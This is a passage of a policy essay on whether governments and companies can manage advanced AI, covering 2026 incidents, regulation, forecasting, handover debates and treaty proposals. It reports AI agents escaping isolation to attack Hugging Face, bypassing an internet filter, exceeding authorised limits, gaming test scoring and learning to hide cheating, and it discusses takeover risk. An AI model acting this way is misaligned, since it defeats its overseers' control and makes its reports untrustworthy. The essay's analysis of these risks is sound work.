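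### The signals of 2026

The first premise looks right so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the test in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

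Senior people at the companies also gave warnings. In an essay summarised in the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI's abilities were growing quickly, that alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) was not keeping pace, and that the systems were fast becoming harder to monitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

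Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are burning through their investors' money. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with most of Wang's essay but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down. It also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger is the people who control the software. Money might explain why a company wants everybody to slow down, but it doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim made public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

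People can also disagree about what an incident means. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who said of a misbehaving Microsoft chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug. People could read the same log files as evidence that the agents at Hugging Face had cheated in a test or as evidence of how a worse attack might begin.

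Later signals may be harder to see. Companies decide what to disclose, and *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an incident that came before the Hugging Face attack. Training can also remove a signal without removing its cause. Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures on AI risk that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer who sees less cheating after such training can't easily tell whether the model has stopped cheating or is hiding it better.

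### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a much wider pause, after an agent in training got around a filter that restricted its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

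These pauses slow the companies down in a race, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But the companies can end them whenever they like. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

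Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, says in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading AI companies and of a couple of countries, could probably slow AI down if they agreed to. But he adds that none of the company heads wants to go first.

Six of those company heads signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal and external safety audits. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

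*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China also agreed that month to a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An incident channel could help in an emergency, as the Washington–Moscow hotline did, but neither country has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

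The European Union and several American states have binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York has a similar law.

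| Measure | Binding? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | No | Each company decides when to resume |
| **White House accord** | No | Relies on companies policing themselves |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | No | Does not restrict development |
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | Yes | Mainly cover models offered in Europe |
| **EU rules for high-risk uses** | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly concern ordinary products and services |
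| **California's law** | Yes | Fines of at most $1 million per violation |
| **New York's law** | Yes, from January 2027 | Mostly requires disclosure |
| **Federal bills on the most capable models** | Not yet law | Need Trump's signature or two-thirds of Congress |

Leaders have therefore acted faster than Muehlhauser might have expected. However, the measures that directly slowed development were voluntary, and most of the binding ones require companies to publish or report information. Of the binding measures, the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn comes closest to slowing development directly, but it would have helped little in July, when the agents were still in a company's own test.

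### What the new Congress could pass

The outgoing Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass laws restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

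Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. But the poll question combines two different worries, and someone who objects to a data centre next door may have no opinion about superintelligence.

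Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, because Republican voters are about as wary of AI as Democratic ones. Overriding a presidential veto is much harder, because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump says he is "100% in favor" of the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

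The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would do the most to fill the gap in the existing rules. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even inside the company that made it. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two main authors, a Democrat, is strengthening it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. That might produce a better law, but it might also lose the votes the bill needs to pass.

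Wiblin lists ways around a veto. Congress could start with measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft. It could also attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. House leaders from both parties want to use that bill to limit chip sales to China. The Senate can reject unsuitable nominees for relevant posts, and both chambers can question company staff under oath. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

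The same article warns that comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. Democrats disagree about whether to set technical standards, license AI companies like banks, or make them pay for the harm they cause. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

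### Would a bigger warning help?

Wiblin guesses that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could change Trump's mind or give Congress the votes to override him. Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that people should expect little from such events. He used COVID-19 as his test case.

Early in 2021 he told people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, to do everything they could to improve policy on biological risks, which he saw as practice for AI. By the following year he thought they had achieved "approximately nothing", because governments were still paying for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Ending that funding should have been easy, since a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and, by his account, half a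 dozen researchers found the experiments interesting and hardly anybody else gained from them. Restraining AI would mean opposing an enormous industry with a much more abstract argument. So anybody who says governments will act sensibly after an AI warning needs to explain why good advice will influence them more then than it did in 2021.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that governments have acted firmly on other dangers. They fixed the year 2000 bug and tracked asteroids, and after the Cold War the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. He wrote that governments' response depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether someone has a remedy ready. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy fairly easy to influence. Another said that campaigners normally allow six to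 ten years for a major law, so Soares had given up too soon.

A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. If that is right, the conclusion depends more on how difficult AI is to control than on the evidence from COVID-19, and people disagree about that difficulty for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

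In July 2026 the United States stopped federal funding for the experiments Soares had in mind, so one part of the test now has a different result. The warning did change policy, but only in one country and more than six years after the outbreak in Wuhan. A response that slow would be of little use if advanced AI arrives as early as the shorter forecasts suggest.

The response to the AI incidents was quicker. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, the company responsible had paused much of its work, its main competitor was calling for a slower pace, and the two superpowers had agreed to tell each other about incidents. One of Soares's readers had suggested that a warning might persuade companies to slow down even if policy didn't change. But by early December, almost five months after the attack, Congress had still not passed a law on the most capable models. Soares looks too pessimistic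 about whether anyone would react, but he may still be right that governments won't react strongly enough.

### When alarm leads to bad policy

A strong reaction to a shock can also be the wrong one, because a shock gives influence to whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan fits the danger. After terrorists killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein found it much easier to make their case. They argued that Iraq might give chemical or biological weapons to terrorists. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons, and Iraq had played no part in the 2001 attacks.

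The most drastic plan on AI is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, which also notes that superintelligence would be hard to define in law. Crowell & Moring list criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without permission. Some current systems can arguably do both, so the ban could cover much more than superintelligence unless a system had to meet all the criteria.

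Wiblin expects a serious incident to bring in legislators who know less about AI, and an angry public that might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. He recommends drafting good laws now. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar case and says that almost no one is doing this work.

Alarm might also speed up AI development. A president who sees AI agents break into well-defended computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, could conclude either that the technology is too dangerous to build or that his country must have it before China does.

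Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems and fewer outsiders could study their faults. They prefer policies that help society withstand accidents and attacks, whatever their source.

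### Would the measures be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor are also the best-known defenders of the view that institutions will adapt to AI much as they adapted to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting those products into widespread use are separate stages, and that each takes time. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect hospitals and banks to be at least as slow to use AI for important decisions, partly because of safety rules. On this view, the effects of AI will unfold over decades, which gives regulators and courts time to learn.

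They also distinguish what an AI system is able to do from the power people give it. A company is unlikely to let an AI run anything important until it has proved reliable at something less important, so faults should appear while they can do little harm. Engineers already know how to limit a system's permissions, monitor it and make it fail safely. The AI itself doesn't have to be perfect either. A model that writes an email lacks the information to determine whether the email will be used for fraud, but an email filter can still stop the fraud.

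Christiano thinks there is little time for any of this. In his lectures he said there was a high risk that within three years AI systems would take over, running things as people do now, with nobody able to stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower, but thinks the risk is still exceptionally high with realistic policies. He also acknowledged that the estimate is only his opinion, because there is no model or record of similar cases to base it on.

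He argues that companies train AI by rewarding models for high scores, which models can get by cheating, so training can produce models that cheat, lie and manipulate people. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face developed in almost the same way as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. He expects AI to start automating AI research in the next year or two, and much more capable systems could follow quickly.

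*Elites and AI* presents Christiano as one of the optimists. At the time, he expected each difficult control problem to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, so that developers could practise. He also expected commercial incentives to keep AI under control, since nobody wants to buy a system that doesn't do as it is told. The incidents of 2026 fit the first expectation quite well. The argument for the second is incomplete, because customers pay for a system that seems to be under control and may not be able to tell whether it is.

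Yudkowsky has long been more pessimistic than Christiano. In a passage that one of Soares's readers quotes, he compares AI with nuclear weapons, which a few great powers could control because uranium and centrifuges were hard to get. But nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" when somebody turned them up past a limit that nobody could predict. He would be more cheerful if making AI more powerful brought no extra wealth, if progress depended only on hardware, and if the button that destroys the world were clearly labelled. If he is right, audits and incident reports do not solve the main problem, because a company could obey every rule and still not know which model it would be unable to control.

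Most of this disagreement is about whether AI can do catastrophic harm before people use it widely. If it can't, the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe gives real protection. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's own test, not in a bank or a hospital, and they got further than their permissions were supposed to allow. That counts against the idea that people will decide how much power an AI has. Ordinary defences eventually worked, though, since Hugging Face announced the attack within days of its end and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. We can't tell from one survivable attack whether the same defences would work against a much more capable system.

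Irving takes a position between the two sides. He told Tom Reed in an interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence and that the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why the question is hard to settle. There is no agreed measure of AI's capabilities or of our means of controlling them, although people often say that the capabilities are growing faster. Control may still be adequate as the gap widens, if there was more than enough to begin with, and it may already be inadequate even if the gap stays the same.

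### The weakest premise

The third premise is now the weakest, because even people who have worked on the problem inside the leading companies can't give a convincing reason to believe it. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before passengers board, and a lack of proof that it is dangerous would not be enough. The second premise is only half true, since leaders have acted but have mostly bound themselves to very little.

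A rough calculation shows how much each premise matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of visible signals is 95%, and that leaders take serious measures 70% of the time if they see signals and never otherwise. The outcome is good 60% of the time with measures and 30% without them, because AI may turn out to be easy to control. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 50%. (Multiplying the three premises together gives only 40%, because it leaves out the cases where people are lucky.)

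| Change | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| **None** | 50% |
| **Signals become certain** | 51% |
| **Leaders always act on signals** | 58.5% |
| **Measures work 90% of the time** | 70% |

On these figures, more warnings would therefore add very little. Leaders who always acted on warnings would help more, but measures that work would help most. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would start with a much higher figure than 30% for the outcome without special measures, so any of these changes would add less. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would put that figure close to zero and doubt that audits and incident reports could raise it much.

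## Ways to raise competence or gain time

Nobody has yet shown how to control advanced AI reliably, and institutions may be too weak to find a method or make everyone use it. People who hold this view recommend putting extra effort into the hardest problems, improving collective judgement, using AI to help people make decisions, or agreeing to slow AI development.

### Spending most where society is weakest

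Muehlhauser, who raised the question in a post for MIRI, proposed there spending the most on the problems society handles worst. He compared society to a five-foot-three person who wants to play professional basketball and has to practise far more than he would for a sport that suited him.

Spending more helps if the extra effort can make up for an institution's weakness. American money got COVID-19 vaccines to market in record time, but it couldn't have fixed the rules that kept laboratories from using their own tests. Extra spending helps most when a few capable people can do a job for everybody, as in research on controlling AI. It helps least when every government has to do its part, because the money passes through the failing institutions.

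The alternative is to improve institutions in general. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) compares humanity to a tightrope walker. She could guard separately against each danger, such as a gust of wind or a trembling leg, but a balancing pole helps with all of them. The pole represents a group's ability to combine what its members know.

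Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and all other dangers together carry 4%. A programme that cuts the AI risk by a tenth removes one percentage point. A general reform would have to cut every risk by about 7% to do as well. If the two figures were swapped, it would have to cut every risk by only about 3% to match the programme. Targeted work is therefore better when one danger dominates, and general reform is better when there are many dangers or nobody knows which will come first.

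Targeted work is also faster, since a government can set up an agency in months but may need decades to change how its officials think. Another drawback of general competence is that a government that gets better at everything also gets better at building dangerous technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends both targeted and general work. That seems sensible, but if advanced AI is only a few years away, most general reforms will come too late.

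### Better forecasts, and officials who ignore them

Researchers have thoroughly tested one part of collective judgement, forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions, such as training in probability or working in a group. It also gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records and put the best forecasters together in teams.

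*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports the results of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project that Tetlock helped lead. The project's forecasts beat those of a comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. However, most of the questions resolved within a year or so, and accuracy over such periods doesn't guarantee accuracy about rare disasters decades away.

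Prediction markets are another way to combine what people know. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which such a market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than past trends did. Someone who tries to manipulate the price may even make it more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator.

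Prediction markets are less useful for distant catastrophes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an engineered pandemic kills 1% of humanity by 2050, and it trades at 3 cents. A trader who is sure this won't happen can sell the contract for 3 cents, but she has to set aside 97 cents of her own until 2050 to cover a possible loss. Unless the market pays interest on that money, she earns a total of about 3% over 24 years. She could earn more from a savings account, so she has little reason to sell, even if the price is too high. Markets on human extinction have the further problem that nobody who bet on it could collect if it happened.

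Officials may not use forecasts even when they are good. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its forecasts with the agencies' ordinary reports, asking readers what probabilities the reports implied. The market's probabilities were on average about 11 percentage points closer to what happened. The agencies closed the market anyway. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed people in the national security agencies and attributed its failure largely to bureaucratic obstacles.

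Some of this resistance is reasonable. Telling a minister that war has a 15% chance, without giving reasons, does little to help her decide what to do. But officials also have a selfish motive, since a published probability makes it easy to show later that they ignored a warning. The British government started its own forecasting platform in 2020, and more than a thousand officials had taken part within a year. This participation shows interest in forecasting, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts changed any decisions.

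Committees might also work better if they ran their meetings differently. In experiments that Yang and Sandberg summarise, small groups did better when members were good at reading each other and spoke for roughly equal amounts of time, while individual intelligence mattered much less. But in experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), members' intelligence explained most of the difference between groups. Few of these studies involve emergencies, and Yang and Sandberg leave open whether the findings apply in an emergency.

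A standing body for catastrophic risk would at least make somebody responsible for using the forecasts. Such a body is hard to keep, because an office that prepares for rare dangers looks idle in most years. The White House set up a pandemic team after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 and merged it into other offices in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19. President Biden restored it in 2021. Congress also ordered a government assessment of catastrophic risks in 2022, but an assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

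### AI as forecaster, mediator and inspector

AI could make good judgement much easier to get. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the best AI model it had tested had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. A small ministry could then have thousands of good forecasts a day, though this wouldn't give officials any more reason to heed them.

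AI may also help people reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). In small groups, more than 5,700 people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each participant first wrote down an opinion privately. One AI model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. Participants ranked these and criticised the winner. The AI then revised it, and they voted again.

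In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points by the end. In its revisions, the AI gave weight to critics' views as well as the majority's. A virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

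This is promising early evidence, but 56% is a narrow margin, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. More importantly, the participants had little to lose by agreeing. Governments negotiating over vaccines and pathogen samples disagree because their interests conflict, and a better-written statement wouldn't change that. An AI mediator might still help them find trades that both sides want.

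Verifying treaties is a third possible use. An AI inspector could examine the work in a rival's data centre, report only whether the work broke the rules, and then be erased, which would protect the rival's secrets. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, describes remote methods of checking chips as immature and would rely at first on human inspectors with physical access.

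### Handing over decisions instead of improving them

A health ministry that uses an AI to plan for epidemics could make better decisions for as long as the AI is good, even as its own officials become less competent. At first, officials would check every recommendation. If the AI turned out to be right more often than they were, they would check less, and the ministry would become faster and cheaper to run. Ten years later, there might be nobody left there who could plan without the AI or tell whether its advice was bad.

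In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and those that keep humans involved may lose to faster rivals. Companies could then press for laws that suit them, and governments that no longer depend on people's taxes could more easily agree.

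Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison for what could happen when people are no longer economically necessary. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments are unaccountable. Norway is an exception, and it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions although they no longer work, but they are only a partial test because their countries still depend on workers. So people can keep power after they stop being economically necessary, but it probably helps to have strong institutions beforehand.

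In late November 2026, a public dispute arose over "handoverism", the idea that humans should let AI take charge. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees believed people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Meta's Wang and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had both spoken in favour of human control that month.

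Amodei denied holding the view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a specific task, such as designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often worthwhile. He still wants limits on AI building its own successors.

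Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives its model, but companies decide for themselves what to do with such advice.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies have no better plan than handing control to AI, though they know people don't want this. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed that people stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level. Mowshowitz says that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set the limit. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

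Amodei's distinction is useful, but the ministry in the example gave the AI one task after another without ever deciding to let it govern. A better test is whether people could still notice bad advice, reject it and manage without the AI. The deliberation experiment only partly passes. Participants criticised the AI's draft and chose the final statement themselves, but they could not check whether the statement described the group fairly because they did not see each other's opinions. Officials who relied on AI to run an economy would find the test much harder to pass.

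### Proposals to slow or stop AI

The remaining response is to gain time. MIRI, the campaign group ControlAI and Amodei all want an agreement, but they disagree about what it should restrict.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What could continue | China's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models and AI for specific tasks | Leads the agreement with the United States |
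| **ControlAI's ban** | Development of superintelligence | Other AI, including for defence | One of the countries to persuade or deter |
| **Amodei's pacing** | The speed of progress, especially AI building its own successors | Training of more capable models, with more checks | Cooperates where possible, under continued chip controls |

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than some well-known 2025 models used. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

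The draft also restricts research, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years and fewer than 16 after eight, so inspectors could no longer find it. According to the draft, restricting research looks feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

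Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement with China that didn't bind other countries might last a couple of years. The treaty they propose could remain in force for decades, but the United States would give up its lead. They accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence, such as sharing information.

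Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants a narrower ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down on the way to superintelligence does nothing to remove the danger. He points to a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Perrigo (2026) describes the bill and similar efforts in the United States in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A ban on superintelligence alone would affect less of the industry than MIRI's treaty, but regulators would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had finished building it.

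Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that a ban could block tools people need against other dangers. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus. Scher and colleagues would allow AI built for particular purposes, so a vaccine-design system could be legal. But if the best vaccines require a very capable general system, some people would die waiting for them.

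In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He first wants every leading company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He then wants democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of development, and later to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

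In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. It also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant party joined. He adds that companies already give evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and that audits may achieve little unless someone can enforce them.

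Amodei's plan in particular gives Chinese leaders little reason to join, because it is designed to keep China behind. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. MIRI's treaty offers China equality, so it is more attractive to Chinese leaders, but persuading the US government to accept it would be much harder.

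Governments would also have to want an agreement. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Trump has called the fear that AI could take over a "hoax", and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says companies already have strong incentives to be safe. But Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

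### Could an incompetent society stop?

A society too incompetent to manage AI may also be too incompetent to stop it. In a passage about children and a bomb, which MIRI quotes, Bostrom thought the chance that everyone would put the bomb down was "almost negligible". This objection is serious, but managing AI and stopping it require different abilities.

To manage advanced AI, developers need a method of control that works, and they have to apply it correctly to every dangerous model. Governments can halt development without understanding how the models think, but they need to count chips, inspect buildings and punish violations. They can also err on the side of strictness, because approving a dangerous model may be irreversible, whereas banning a harmless one means people lose its benefits.

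As an invented example, suppose developers release five dangerous models a year, handle each one safely 98% of the time, and a single failure is fatal. The chance of getting through five years is then about 60%. An agreement to halt these releases that had a 10% chance of collapsing each year would give about the same odds, even if every collapse led to disaster. People would still have to manage AI when the agreement ended, so it helps only if researchers or institutions use the time to improve.

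Stopping a technology can be harder than regulating it. American officials could license and tax alcohol, but they couldn't enforce a ban on it between 1920 and 1933, because it was easy to make and millions of people wanted it. Advanced AI is also in great demand, but for now only a few companies can make the chips it needs. If dangerous systems become cheap to train, a ban on them will be harder to enforce.

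Whether governments could stop AI development depends largely on why society is failing to manage it. They might well be able to stop it if the problem is that nobody knows how to control AI. But if rivals are cutting corners on safety because they don't trust each other, that distrust will also make it hard for them to agree to stop. Inspections could reduce the distrust, but only if governments want an agreement enough to let inspectors in. Society has both problems in 2026, and chip inspections address only the distrust.
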